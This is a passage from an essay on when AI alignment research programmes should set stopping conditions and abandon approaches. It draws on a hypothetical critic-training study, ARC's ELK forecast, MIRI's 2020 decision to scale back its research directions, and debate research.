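The team should write a stopping condition before the work begins, while nobody has yet invested much. It should include the result the team needs, the deadline, the resources the team may use, who will judge the result, and what happens if the team doesn't achieve it.

Suppose a team wants to know whether training with a critic helps when a weak judge assesses computer programs. It might decide to compare training with and without a critic on three families of models, using a fixed amount of computing time over the next twelve months. It will continue if the critic raises accuracy on new problems by at least five percentage points in two of the three families. If accuracy rises that much in only one family, the team may change the method once and take another three months. Otherwise it publishes the results and stops. Someone outside the team checks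 the figures.

Forecasts and warning signs often lack some of these parts. ARC's 2021 forecast for eliciting latent knowledge had a date, but ARC didn't say what it would do if it made no progress by then. The ARC researcher's later "red flag" had no date.

Any deadline risks ending work that would have succeeded. In the earlier example, suppose another project offers a steady 10% chance of success per year at the same cost. The original project has about a 10.6% chance of succeeding in the next year after two failed years, and about 7.1% after three. A team that compares only the chances for the coming year would therefore switch after three years. But if the approach could have worked, there is a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance that three years would not have been enough. Waiting five years would reduce this to about 8%, but the team would spend two more years on every approach that can't work.

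### MIRI's decision in 2020

In 2017 MIRI began a set of research directions that became its main research effort. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020) reported limited progress and said that MIRI's research leaders were turning much of their attention to finding more promising paths. MIRI (2020) quoted Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the directions had "largely failed", by which he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them MIRI's main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that progress had been less concrete than expected and that MIRI was scaling the work back.

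MIRI dropped the directions although nobody had proved that they couldn't work and it had no better plan ready. Soares described the organisation as regrouping. Lakatos expected scientists to leave a programme mainly when a better rival overtook it, but a better rival may take a long time to appear. MIRI dropped only the directions that had disappointed it and continued its older research on the theory of agents.

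The case is less useful as an example of salvage because MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't tell which assumption failed or whether any part is worth keeping. The leaders also used their own hope as a criterion, which nobody else could check.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update, which quotes Soares on the 2020 decision, says MIRI should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. This is easier if people don't treat stopping as an admission that they should never have started. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee speaking personally called an ambitious research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so it may not have been the project Soares was discussing.

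Debate shows the opposite risk of stopping too soon. The first protocol to address obfuscated arguments came three years after Barnes and Christiano described them, so a team with a two-year limit would have stopped before then. But Barnes and Christiano had published the problem with examples, so somebody else could have continued from there.

A team that stops can also say what would justify starting again and leave its measurements for others to use. Chemists who gave up on Prout's hypothesis still recorded chlorine's atomic weight as about 35.5, and physicists later explained that figure.
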